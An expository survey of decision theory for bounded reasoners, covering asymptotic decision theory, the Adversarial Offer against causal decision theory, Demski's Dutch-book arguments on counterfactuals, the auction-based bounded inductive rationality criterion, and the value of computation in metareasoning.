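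This problem is fair by the theory's original definition, because any agent that takes the same box gets the same payoff. A stricter definition requires that the agent never expect to have done better by optimising for some other model. That definition excludes this problem but admits a version in which the predictor targets whoever is choosing. No agent can get more than $10 in that version.

The paper that introduced ADT claimed to prove that an optimiser does at least as well in the long run as every strategy available to it. This is false even without a hostile predictor. Suppose the agent gets 1 for making the same move as an opponent who uses the same probabilities. Always going left earns 1, and so does always going right. The original optimiser treats them as tied and mixes them equally, so the two players match only half the time and it earns 0.5. The proof had assumed that strategies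 with equal payoffs also behave alike. (The two-box problem affects only a later version of the optimiser. The original is defined by a limit that a predictor may be unable to compute.)

Researchers put the theory aside for a while because they thought two copies of the agent would crash in a game of chicken. In this game, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants to go straight while the other swerves. In one model, the other driver knows the agent's strategy and responds to it, so going straight makes the other driver swerve. If both agents use this model, both go straight.

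The defence is that the crashes would eventually refute the model. That works only if a model must treat two strategies alike whenever they always make the same moves. Otherwise, the model can correctly predict that the agent will crash and still predict that a simple program that always goes straight would not crash.

The agent can do badly in chicken even without that model. Suppose swerving pays 0.8, going straight pays 1 if the other driver swerves, and a crash pays nothing. The agent has two models:

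- The copy model puts the strategy it receives into both cars. The best strategy is then to swerve 90 per cent of the time, which earns 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.81.
- The fixed-opponent model puts the strategy into one car and leaves the real agent in the other. Going straight then earns the probability that the real agent swerves.

If the agent always used the copy model, it would swerve 90 per cent of the time. Going straight would then be worth 0.9 in the fixed-opponent model, so the agent would switch to that model. If it always used the fixed-opponent model, it would come to swerve about 80 per cent of the time, because it would go straight whenever it estimated the value of doing so at more than 0.8. The expected payoff in that model would then be only 0.8, and the agent would switch back to the copy model.

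In one stable outcome, the agent uses the copy model on 90 per cent of days and the fixed-opponent model on the other 10 per cent, without being able to predict which it will use. It then swerves 81 per cent of the time, and both models offer 0.81. But its twin uses the fixed-opponent model on the same days as the agent, and on those days they crash. The agent averages 0.9 × 0.81, or 0.729, which is less than it would get by always swerving. The filter removes neither model, because both correctly return 0.729 for the agent itself.

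*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) accepts this game as a counterexample to a conjecture left open in an earlier post by the same author. The conjecture was that in fair problems, under the stricter definition, the agent would do as well in the long run as an optimiser for the true model. The later post proves a similar result for an agent with stricter filters. One filter takes the gap between what a model predicts its optimiser will earn and what the agent earns in that model on the days when the agent uses it, and multiplies this gap by the probability that the agent uses the model.

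For the fixed-opponent model, the gap is 0.81 − 0, and multiplying it by the 10 per cent probability gives 0.081. With a tolerance of 0.01, the agent could use this model on at most about one day in 90. As the tolerance shrinks, the crashes become negligible. Multiplying by the probability also stops a rich trader from using false conditional prices to disqualify a model that the agent almost never uses.

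The proof requires a finite list of models that includes the true one, which must pass the filters. If the list grows, the tolerance has to shrink faster than the list grows, but if it shrinks too fast, the filters will also eliminate the true model. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* does not find a safe rate and suggests that the true model may take uncomputably long to pass the filter.

The stricter filters may also remove ADT's main advantage. A commenter knew of no case where the new agent does better than one that uses a logical inductor's ordinary conditional expectations. If the agent treats those expectations as a model, they always pass the filters. Any other model that passes must agree with them about the action it recommends, so it can't offer a higher payoff. If the commenter is right, the new agent no longer solves Agent Simulates Predictor.

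### The Adversarial Offer

In the two-box problem, the agent believed that a fixed choice of box would earn about $505, when it actually earned about $5. A seller can make money from a belief like this. In the Adversarial Offer, a problem that Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, devised, a buyer may buy one of two boxes for a dollar, or neither. The day before, the seller put three dollars in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both of them know that her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time. The box the buyer takes contains money only if she was wrong, so buying it is worth

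0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25 dollars

on average. An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) buys nothing.

An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) reasons that each box is already either full or empty. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted it would take neither box, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is a half or more. The agent expects to gain at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 dollars, or 50 cents, from buying that box. It buys the box and loses 25 cents on average. After paying, it agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

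Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn this into a guaranteed loss. Suppose the seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and on Monday offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. On Monday the agent forecasts its own Tuesday choice as it would any other event, so it expects to lose 25 cents. It therefore pays the 20 cents, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

One reply is that the situation can't arise, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) suggests investigating this possibility. But the seller needs to predict the buyer's choice only slightly better than chance. If she is right 51 per cent of the time, she can put $2.02 in each box that she expects the buyer to leave. The buyer then expects to gain at least a cent but loses about a cent on average. People are predictable enough for this, judging by an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61 per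 cent more rounds than it lost after about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, she can predict it perfectly.

A buyer who chose a box by tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict would gain 50 cents on average. But CDT never strictly favours tossing a coin, and the seller can leave both boxes empty if she predicts that the buyer will toss one. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a predictor that simulates the buyer four times and leaves the boxes empty unless all four simulations do the same thing. Against this predictor, a buyer who chooses a box by tossing a fair coin loses about 81 cents on average.

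A buyer that suspects the boxes are empty for this reason might decline to buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore also consider a seller who empties the boxes if she sees the buyer take out a coin. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, so a causal agent picks a box without tossing it.

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Wolfgang Schwarz denies that CDT, properly understood, recommends buying a box. He holds that an option must look best at the moment of choice. When the agent is about to buy box 1, it thinks box 2 is more likely to be full, and when it is about to buy nothing, it thinks both are full. No choice is stable, so the agent should stay undecided. If the predictor can't foresee how the indecision will end, the agent makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. If she can foresee it, staying undecided is not stable either. Schwarz still finds buying nothing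 intuitively better than buying a box, and an agent that will buy nothing has no reason to pay on Monday. But he could understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. On that view, an agent that expects to buy a box on Tuesday should pay the 20 cents.

Changing CDT can also avoid some of these losses. An agent that chose a plan for both days at once would refuse to pay on Monday, but it would still buy a box if that were its only decision. An agent could instead hold several probability distributions and judge each option by the one that makes it look worst. For each box, at least one distribution makes it likely that the box is empty, so this agent buys neither. It still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer regard this approach as a substantial change to the theory.

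### When counterfactual and conditional beliefs differ

Abram Demski argues more generally that an agent can lose money for certain whenever its counterfactual expectation for an action differs from its conditional expectation, provided it might take the action. His first version, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, uses a problem in which a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee, and Death has already predicted where he will be and is waiting there. A causal agent that is equally likely to do either thinks it has an even chance of escaping, so as part of its decision it pays 1 for a bet that returns 3 if it survives. Once it has acted, it expects to die, so it accepts 0.5 for agreeing to pay 3 if it survives. The payouts cancel, so the agent loses 0.5 whether or not it survives.

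Demski later gave a version that works for any action the agent might take. Suppose the buyer in the Adversarial Offer thinks it is equally likely to buy either box. For box 1, its counterfactual expectation is a gain of 50 cents and its conditional expectation is a loss of 25 cents. Before the buyer chooses, a bookmaker sells it a contract that pays 50 cents minus its profit on box 1, or nothing if it doesn't buy box 1. If the result is negative, the buyer pays the bookmaker. The buyer values the contract at ½ × (50 + 25), or 37.5 cents, and buys it for 20 cents.

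While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for 10 cents. If the agent considers buying box 1, it uses its counterfactual expectation of a 50-cent profit, so the contract looks worthless. If it considers anything else, the contract is void. So the agent sells the contract no matter what it decides to do, and has lost 10 cents. The bookmaker doesn't need to know which box the agent will buy.

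A commenter on the first version objected that bets can change the decision. An agent that would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits expects going right to end badly. A bet large enough to make going right worthwhile would also remove its reason to expect a bad outcome. Demski replied that the bets can be tiny. If the chance of a cosmic ray is one in a million, the agent would pay a millionth of a unit of utility for a bet that returns 2 units if a cosmic ray makes it go right. While choosing, it would sell the bet back for a tenth of what it paid.

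Another objection is that an agent that takes an action only because of forced exploration may avoid the certain loss. Such an agent chooses what it intends to do, but exploration sometimes overrides that choice. If selling the contract is part of the choice, the agent may still hold the contract on the days when exploration overrides it, which are the days when the contract has value. Demski agrees that this agent is not certain to lose money, but he answers that CDT is supposed to give good advice to every agent, including one that explores, and that its advice here would still lead to a certain loss.

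A causalist can also say that a deterministic agent should know what it will do. Every other action then has probability zero, so the two expectations can differ for those actions without any loss. Demski thinks this rarely describes a bounded agent, because a logical inductor does not usually know in advance which action will look best.

Even so, the argument does not apply to actions with probability zero. Before choosing, the agent values the contract at the probability of the action times the gap between the two expectations, so it would pay nothing for a contract on an action it is sure not to take. The bookmaker also cannot profit by paying the agent to accept an unfavourable contract and then charging it to cancel, because the agent can keep the money and take another action, which voids the contract.

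The argument is also weak for actions that become very unlikely. Suppose the agent in the five-and-ten problem gives "I take 10" a probability of 1/n² on day n, and its conditional and counterfactual expectations for taking 10 differ by a dollar every day. The bookmaker can then gain at most about $1.64 in total. The logical induction criterion allows such a loss, so the gap can last forever. In Garrabrant's example, the conditional expectation is the false one, so matching the counterfactual expectation to it would not help the agent.

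### Counterfactuals as subjective beliefs

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski uses his argument as one constraint in a broader theory. He proposes to treat counterfactual beliefs the way probability theory treats ordinary beliefs, an approach he credits to Sam Eisenstat. The laws of probability rule out certain combinations of beliefs but do not determine how likely rain is. On this view, researchers should look for laws that keep counterfactual beliefs coherent, and need not first find the one correct answer to what would happen if a program did something it does not do.

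A permissive version of the theory has one basic law: if B would lead to A, and B happens, then A happens too. The agent can therefore test a belief about an action by taking it, but the law doesn't constrain beliefs about actions the agent never takes. The agent has no chicken rule, and it isn't forced to explore, because exploring could lead it into a trap. It tries an action that looks worse only if it expects the value of the information to outweigh the loss.

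Demski rejects the permissive version because it allows the gaps that his bookmaker exploits. His restrictive version also requires counterfactual and conditional expectations to converge where the agent gets good feedback. The two expectations may still differ at any given time, and a proof that an action is bad does not have to lower the counterfactual expectation.

This would let the agent cross in Troll Bridge. Suppose its conditional and counterfactual expectations for crossing are both 10. A proof that crossing yields −10 would lower the conditional expectation, but the agent would still cross because it chooses by the counterfactual one. Löb's theorem gives such a proof only if finding it would stop the agent from crossing, so the argument fails and the agent has no reason to change either expectation.

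Demski has not shown how to build an agent like this, but one of his ideas is to change how conditional contracts work. A contract on X given C is usually assembled from two separate bets, one on "X and C" and a hedge that pays if C is false. A proof that C implies "not X" makes "X and C" worthless, so the conditional price of X falls to zero. Demski would instead have traders buy the contract as a single unit that pays out only once C itself is settled. If crossing always went well, the contract's price could then stay high despite a proof that crossing is bad.

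This abandons the ratio formula for conditional probability, even when C has a positive probability. It would probably need the chicken rule again, because the contracts are void for actions the agent never takes. In a later discussion, Demski conceded that the wrong initial division of wealth among traders could still make the agent refuse to cross.

He expects that any guarantee of learning will need an assumption about traps, such as that there are none and that the agent is nearly certain of this. Without such an assumption, an agent may start out believing that the ten-dollar note is dangerous and that testing this is not worth the risk. It will then keep taking the five dollars. The restrictive version requires the agent's expectations to converge only where feedback is good, and an agent that never takes the ten gets no feedback about it.

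## Judging hypotheses by the rewards they deliver

An agent can also do without beliefs about the actions it doesn't take. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) sets a standard for an agent's choices and the rewards it earns. The agent considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a reward for taking it. Roughly, if a hypothesis promises more than the agent expects to earn, the agent may reject it only after trying its recommendations and finding that the rewards fall short of those promised.

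### Promises, tests and records

In each round t, the agent faces a finite set of options, which may vary. It chooses one, states an estimate eₜ of the reward it will get, and then receives a reward rₜ. A hypothesis recommends one of the options and promises a reward hₜ. The estimate, reward and promised reward all lie between zero and one. The theory does not define what rewards the other options would have given.

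The agent does not overestimate if, for every ε > 0, the average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds is below ε once T is large enough. The rest of the standard uses four terms:

- The agent rejects a hypothesis in round t if hₜ > eₜ, so that the hypothesis promises more than the agent expects.
- A test set for a hypothesis is a set of rounds in which the agent took the option that the hypothesis recommended.
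- The record of a hypothesis is the sum of rₜ − hₜ over the rounds so far in its test set.
- The agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects it only finitely often, or if the record falls without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) for a set of hypotheses does not overestimate and covers every hypothesis in the set. The set might contain, for example, every rule that a computer can run within a certain time.

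An agent can easily meet either half of the definition alone. It can avoid overestimating by always estimating 0, or avoid rejecting any hypothesis by always estimating 1. A BRIA has to estimate at least as much as every hypothesis that delivers the rewards it promises, and also earn the rewards it estimates.

A few bad tests are not enough for the agent to reject a hypothesis forever. Suppose a hypothesis promises a reward of 0.9 and following its advice earns 0.7. Each test lowers the hypothesis's record by 0.2. The agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis only if it keeps testing it, though the tests may become very rare.

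A simpler rule would be to follow whichever advice has earned the most when tried. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this can fail because some rounds offer better options than others. Suppose the agent is offered rewards of 0.2 and 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds. One policy always takes the larger reward, and another takes the smallest reward above 0.5, or the larger reward if neither is above 0.5. If the agent tests the better policy only in odd rounds and the worse one only in even rounds, the better policy earns 0.4 per round and the worse one earns 0.6, so the agent follows the worse one. Promises correct for this, because a hypothesis that recommends the larger reward can promise 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even rounds.

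### An auction for the right to choose

Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction among hypotheses in every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth, which may start at zero. It bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and the winning bid becomes the agent's estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance in each round, such as 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n.

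In the five-and-ten problem, taking 5 pays 0.5 and taking 10 pays 1. Suppose hypothesis 1 recommends 5 and promises 0.5, while hypothesis 2 recommends 10 and promises 1. Both start with nothing, and hypothesis 1 wins the tie in the first round.

| Round | Bid for 5 | Bid for 10 | Agent takes | Reward | Wealth of hypothesis 1 afterwards | Wealth of hypothesis 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
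| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.33 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.58 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 10 | 1 | 2.78 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 10 | 1 | 2.95 | 1.09 |

By round 5, hypothesis 2 has saved enough of its allowance to win. From round 6 on, it has enough to bid the full amount it promises, so it wins every round and gets its bid back each time.

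A rich hypothesis can only delay this. Suppose hypothesis 1 starts with 99, promises 1 for taking 5, and wins all ties. It pays 1 and gets back 0.5 in every round, so after 208 rounds it can no longer afford to bid 1. Hypothesis 2 has saved about 1.5 by then and takes over. Hypothesis 1 can still win when its allowance has built up again, but only about once each time the number of rounds grows by 65 per cent.

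The rich trader in Garrabrant's example lost nothing, because its bets against taking 10 were void. In the auction, a hypothesis can oppose an action only by outbidding the hypotheses that recommend it. The hypothesis loses money if its own advice then earns less than it bid.

The auction guarantees both halves of the definition. No hypothesis can bid more than its wealth, so its wealth never becomes negative. All the money comes from rewards and allowances, so the agent's total estimates can exceed its total rewards by at most the total allowances. With the allowance above, this limit is about 24 over the first million rounds, and the average overestimation goes to zero.

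If the agent rejects a hypothesis, the hypothesis had too little wealth to bid its full promise, so its wealth was below 1. Its wealth is at least its total allowance plus its record in the rounds it won, so that record must be below 1 minus the total allowance, which grows without limit. If the agent never tested the hypothesis, the allowance alone would eventually let the hypothesis bid its full promise.

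### Testing actions without an exploration rule

Every BRIA that covers "take 10, promise 1" learns to take 10, whether or not it uses an auction. The hypothesis delivers exactly what it promises, so its record is zero on every test set, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. After the last rejection, the agent's estimate is always 1. Because the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must approach 1, so the fraction of rounds in which it takes 5 goes to zero.

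The BRIA criterion allows an agent to settle only on the ten, whereas the logical induction criterion allowed it to settle on either note. This result does not require a proof of what the ten pays, and the argument also works if the note is in a sealed envelope.

The agent tests an action because a hypothesis promises more reward from it than the agent expects to earn, not because a rule makes it explore at random. If no hypothesis promises more than 0.3 from a third action, an agent that already earns 1 never has to try it.

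This doesn't protect the agent from traps. If taking 10 were fatal, the agent in the table would still have taken it in round 5, because hypothesis 2 promised a reward of 1. Any broad set of hypotheses contains some that make false promises about dangerous actions. An agent that followed one of these into a trap and never earned anything again could still meet the criterion, because no hypothesis could then deliver a higher reward.

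### Computability and guaranteed rewards

Running the auction takes little more time than running the hypotheses. If each hypothesis takes time on the order of g(t) in round t, the agent takes time on the order of g(t) × q(t), where q(t) can grow as slowly as one likes. The agent starts paying allowances to new hypotheses gradually, so it only has to run finitely many at once. Finding the highest bid is also much easier than finding prices that no trader can exploit.

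But the agent can't be quite as fast as its hypotheses. Suppose it covered every hypothesis that runs in time of the order of g(t), and ran that fast itself. One of these hypotheses would run the agent's own program, recommend an option the agent does not take, and promise a reward of 1. The agent could never test this hypothesis, yet would reject it whenever its own estimate was below 1. So if the agent has more than one option and an estimate below 1 in infinitely many rounds, it must be slower than the hypotheses it covers.

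The five-and-ten argument extends to any option with a guaranteed reward. Suppose that in each round t an efficient rule can compute Lₜ and identify an option that pays at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it. Then a BRIA's long-run average reward is at least the average of Lₜ. In the Adversarial Offer, for example, the buyer can always break even by buying nothing, so a BRIA at least breaks even on average in the long run, and the seller cannot keep making money from it.

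Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that BRIAs learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor always foresees the choice, taking one box guarantees a million dollars. The same theorem can lead to the opposite choice with other predictors. Suppose the predictor in Garrabrant's version announces p, its probability that the agent will take 5. A hypothesis that recommends 10 and promises 10 + 100 × p (scaled to fit between zero and one) always delivers what it promises. A BRIA must then earn at least that much on average, which it can do only by nearly always taking 10. Once the predictor learns this, the agent earns about 10 a round, like the agents that explored.

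### Betting on what the agent cannot compute

Suppose that in each round t the agent can take either a sure reward of xₜ or a bet that pays 1 if the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of pi is a 1. A hypothesis that recommends the sure reward and promises xₜ always delivers that reward, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least xₜ.

Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If no rule as fast as the agent can predict these digits better than chance, the bet pays 0.5 on average in the rounds when the agent tests it. The record rises by about 0.01 per test, so the agent cannot keep rejecting this hypothesis. The same is true of one that promises 0.499, and so on. (The promise has to be slightly below one half. The record of a hypothesis that promised exactly one half would wander up and down, and the agent might reject it only when the record was very low.)

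In the long run, the agent must therefore estimate at least the larger of xₜ and 0.5, and it must earn that much on average. Since it can't predict the digits, it has to take the bet when xₜ is below 0.5 and the sure reward when xₜ is above 0.5, with exceptions that become negligible.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an option's payoffs look random to every rule that runs as fast as the agent, and an efficient rule can compute their means, a BRIA earns at least the average of those means in the long run. They prove a similar theorem for truly random payoffs. When all the options are lotteries with easily computed means, a BRIA comes to maximise expected reward, although the definition of a BRIA does not mention expected reward.

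### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

Some problems have no consistent answer for an agent that knows every logical truth. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent chooses between a safe option that pays 0.5 and a risky one that pays 1 if the agent's program takes the safe option in that round, and nothing otherwise. Whichever option the agent knows it will take, the other looks better. A deterministic agent therefore cannot both know what it will do and always take the best option.

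A BRIA avoids this difficulty. The hypothesis "take the safe option" promises 0.5 and delivers 0.5, so the agent's average reward must be at least 0.5 in the long run. The risky option gives no reward whenever the agent takes it, so the agent nearly always takes the safe one.

This agent does badly by the usual standard in research on repeated choice, which requires average regret against the best fixed option to go to zero. In each round where the agent took the safe option, the risky one would count as having been worth 1. For a deterministic agent, the results depend on how often it takes the safe option.

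| Share of rounds with the safe option | Average reward | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| None | 0 | 0.50 |

No deterministic agent can get its average regret below 0.25, and an agent that reaches 0.25 earns only half as much as a BRIA.

An agent can bring its regret to zero by tossing a coin that the environment cannot predict. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that computers can nearly always do this. An adversary would need to know the program's code, the exact state of the machine and any random input, such as a video stream, to predict the toss. But they can imagine agents without such a coin, and find it odd for a theory of learning to depend on how rare those agents are.

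Low regret can also mean low reward when the agent can randomise. Oesterheld and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem in which p is the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 pays p/4 more. The expected reward is

1/4 + p/2 + (1 − p) × p/4,

and the expected regret is p²/4. An agent that always takes option 1 earns 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25. An agent that always takes option 2 has no regret but earns only 0.25, the lowest possible reward.

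A causal decision theorist could reply that option 2 is the right choice, since it never pays less than option 1 at a given p. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge this dispute and offer another case, in which both options pay 1/4 + p/2, so the causal theorist has no reason to prefer option 2. An agent that always takes option 1 earns 0.75 and one that never does earns 0.25, but a standard based on regret treats them as equally good because every agent has zero regret.

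### Two such agents in a game

When two BRIAs play each other, they may learn to cooperate. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. These payoffs can be divided by four to fit the theory. Each player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it can guarantee itself with a single fixed move. Such results are called folk theorems. Conversely, every BRIA whose hypotheses include the simple fixed moves gets at least its guaranteed amount in the long run.

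The proof uses two agents that coordinate their tests. Each agent's estimate lies between 1 and 3, and in most rounds they both cooperate. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 4 exceeds that estimate, so the agent must test it. But the agent tests it only in rounds when the other agent also defects, so the hypothesis earns 1 and its record falls. Neither agent considers future rounds, unlike the players in the folk theorems for repeated games, who cooperate to avoid later punishment.

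The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but two agents built by different designers would have no obvious reason to time their tests this way. The theorem also allows much less attractive outcomes. One player could always cooperate while the other defected half the time, for average payoffs of 1.5 and 3.5 respectively. In matching pennies, where a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, no fixed move guarantees more than 0, so a BRIA could lose 99 per cent of the time. It could avoid this if one of its options were to toss a coin that its opponent could not predict, because it would learn that this option yields 0.5 on average. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies of BRIAs' moves converge to equilibria.

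### Slow learning and neglected days

A good hypothesis far down the list may go untested for a very long time. If hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n, hypothesis number 10 needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save 0.5, if it wins nothing before then. An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) also meets the theory's requirements and cuts the wait to about 660 rounds, but it raises the limit on total overestimation in the first million rounds from about 24 to about 3,300. The theory does not specify how well an agent should do with a fixed amount of computing time, which work on bounded optimality aims to determine.

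Because the guarantees concern averages over all rounds, a BRIA can also fail forever on important days that become rare. Suppose the agent can always take a safe option worth 0.6, but on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, hypothesis 1 recommends an option worth 0 and promises a reward of 1. With the first allowance, the hypothesis receives about 0.69 between one of these days and the next, which is enough to outbid the safe option every time. The agent therefore gets nothing on any of these days, but it is still a BRIA because the fraction of days on which this happens tends to zero.

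### Plans and beliefs

A BRIA considers only the reward in the current round. If studying gave no reward in that round but raised every later reward, a hypothesis that recommended studying could truthfully promise only zero, and the agent would have no reason to follow it.

Letting hypotheses bid for whole plans creates new problems. Suppose a plan will yield a reward of 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, and the outcome becomes known halfway through. A hypothesis should be willing to bid 0.5 for it. But if a rival can force a sale at 0.6 whenever the news is good, the original bidder gets 0.6 or 0.1, an average of 0.35. A plan that always yields 0.4 could then win the auction. If no one can force a sale, a bidder with a bad plan may stay in control until the plan ends.

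*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical system that builds on an older design by Baum. Each winning language-model agent pays its bid to the previous winner, which connects the steps of a task. One such population improved from 15.9 to 57 per cent on a set of mathematics problems.

A BRIA also lacks the coherent beliefs of a logical inductor. It estimates only the reward it is about to receive, and need not assign probabilities to sentences or estimate rewards for the options it passes up. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a modified criterion could also imply the kind of coherence that Garrabrant and colleagues proved for logical inductors.

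Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer conjecture that logical inductors with randomised or pseudorandom choices could be used to build BRIAs. Such an agent would have to explore less and less often, because exploring at a constant rate would keep its average reward in the five-and-ten problem below 1, the value a BRIA's average must approach.

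## Choosing what to compute

A logical inductor's algorithm follows a fixed schedule that doesn't depend on what the agent has to decide. An agent with an hour left before an important choice may therefore use that hour on unrelated questions. The auction among hypotheses has a similar limitation, because it runs every hypothesis admitted so far, regardless of how much the day's choice matters.

### Effort spent on the wrong questions

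Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. They say their algorithm lacks two that concern effort. One is efficiency, which means running fast enough to use in practice. The other is decision rationality, the ability to concentrate on the claims that matter to a decision and use only the resources needed to make the right choice clear. For example, someone curious about Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) cannot tell the algorithm to work on sentences that might prove or refute it.

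The betting standard requires a reasoner to answer questions that no decision depends on. For example, a logical inductor has to learn to assign accurate probabilities to the nth digit of pi by day n. But the standard allows a serious mistake about the one sentence that matters to the agent's most important choice.

The statistician Leonard Savage raised the general difficulty in 1967. Someone who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to obey probability theory fully, which is wasteful if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to think this would lead to paradox but could not prove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the passage from Savage's draft because the journal misprinted it.

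I. J. Good replied in 1983 by imagining an accomplice who knows the digit but reveals too little for the bettor to work it out. The bettor can then be uncertain about what the accomplice knows without breaking the laws of probability, but Good's device gives no rule for when the bettor should calculate the digit.

### What a computation is worth

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice between a sure reward of 0.6 and an option that pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰-th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. That digit is probably out of reach, so suppose that the digit is a nearer one, which the agent can compute at some cost before it chooses. The value of a computation c is the expected best payoff after running it, minus the best expected payoff now, minus the cost:

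E[maxₐ E[U(a) | result of c]] − maxₐ E[U(a)] − cost(c),

where U(a) is the payoff of action a.

If the agent gives the digit an even chance of being 1, its best expected payoff now is 0.6. If it computes the digit, half the time it will find a 1 and collect 1, and otherwise it will take the 0.6. Its expected payoff is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6, or 0.8. The computation raises the expected payoff by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the agent should run it if it costs less than that.

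If no efficient trader can predict such digits, a price of one half satisfies the betting standard whether or not the agent goes on to compute the digit. An agent that faces a choice like this every day can therefore satisfy the standard perfectly and still compute too little or too much. If each computation costs 0.05, an agent that never computes gives up an average of 0.15 a day. If each costs 0.5, an agent that always computes loses 0.3 a day compared with one that just takes the 0.6.

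The value of the computation also depends on the size of the sure reward, x. Computing the digit is worth x/2, before the cost, when x is below one half, and (1 − x)/2 when it is above. This value is highest, at 0.25, when the two options look equally good. It falls to zero as x approaches 0 or 1, because the result is then unlikely to matter much. A computation that cannot change the agent's choice is worth nothing, however much the agent learns from it. For example, a partial calculation that moved the probability of a 1 to either 45 or 55 per cent would be useless on its own, because the agent would take the sure 0.6 in both cases.

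### Looking more than one step ahead

Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to run. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014), J. E. Matheson proposed in 1968 to select computations by how much they were expected to improve a decision. Good independently proposed the same idea that year for controlling the search in a chess program. In *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman later applied it to high-stakes medical decisions, where a program must decide how much effort to put into a problem before it acts.

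An exact calculation must account for every computation that might follow. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, avoided this by valuing each step of a search as if it were the last. They showed that this assumption is untenable in general. Still, their program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions the same way, while examining far fewer of them.

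The assumption fails when an agent needs more than one result to change its mind. Suppose a bet pays 1 if two remote binary digits of pi are both 1, the alternative is again a sure 0.6, and each digit costs 0.02 to compute. The bet has a one in four chance of paying. If the agent computes one digit and finds a 1, the chance rises only to one half, so the agent would still take the 0.6. Neither computation has value by itself, so an agent that looks only one step ahead computes nothing.

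A better plan is to compute the first digit and go on to the second only if the first is a 1. Counting costs, the expected payoff is

½ × 0.6 + ½ × (0.8 − 0.02) − 0.02 = 0.67.

The value of the first computation depends on what the agent does next. *Learning to select computations* (2017) therefore defines a computation's value assuming that the agent continues optimally, and subtracts the cost of the whole sequence. According to *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), Callaway and colleagues made the same point about human planning in 2022.

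Hay and colleagues treat the choice of computations as a decision problem. The agent's state is the list of results so far. At each step it either runs another computation, which lowers its utility by a fixed amount c, or stops and takes the action that looks best. They prove that an agent that looks only one step ahead never keeps computing when the best policy would stop. However, it often stops too soon.

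They also prove that under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. In the bet on two digits, perfect information is worth ¼ × 0.4, or 0.1, so the limit is five computations. (The plan above needs 1.5 on average.)

This limit applies only to the average. Hay and colleagues give an example in which one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The agent can simulate the second option any number of times. Suppose each simulation lowers its utility by 0.005. The best policy is to continue until successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 simulations on average. But whenever successes and failures are equal, the agent's beliefs are the same as at the start, so if simulating was worthwhile then, it still is. About seven times in 10,000,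 the agent is still undecided after 18 simulations. By then it has lost 0.09 in utility, more than the 0.083 it would have gained from knowing the true success rate at the start.

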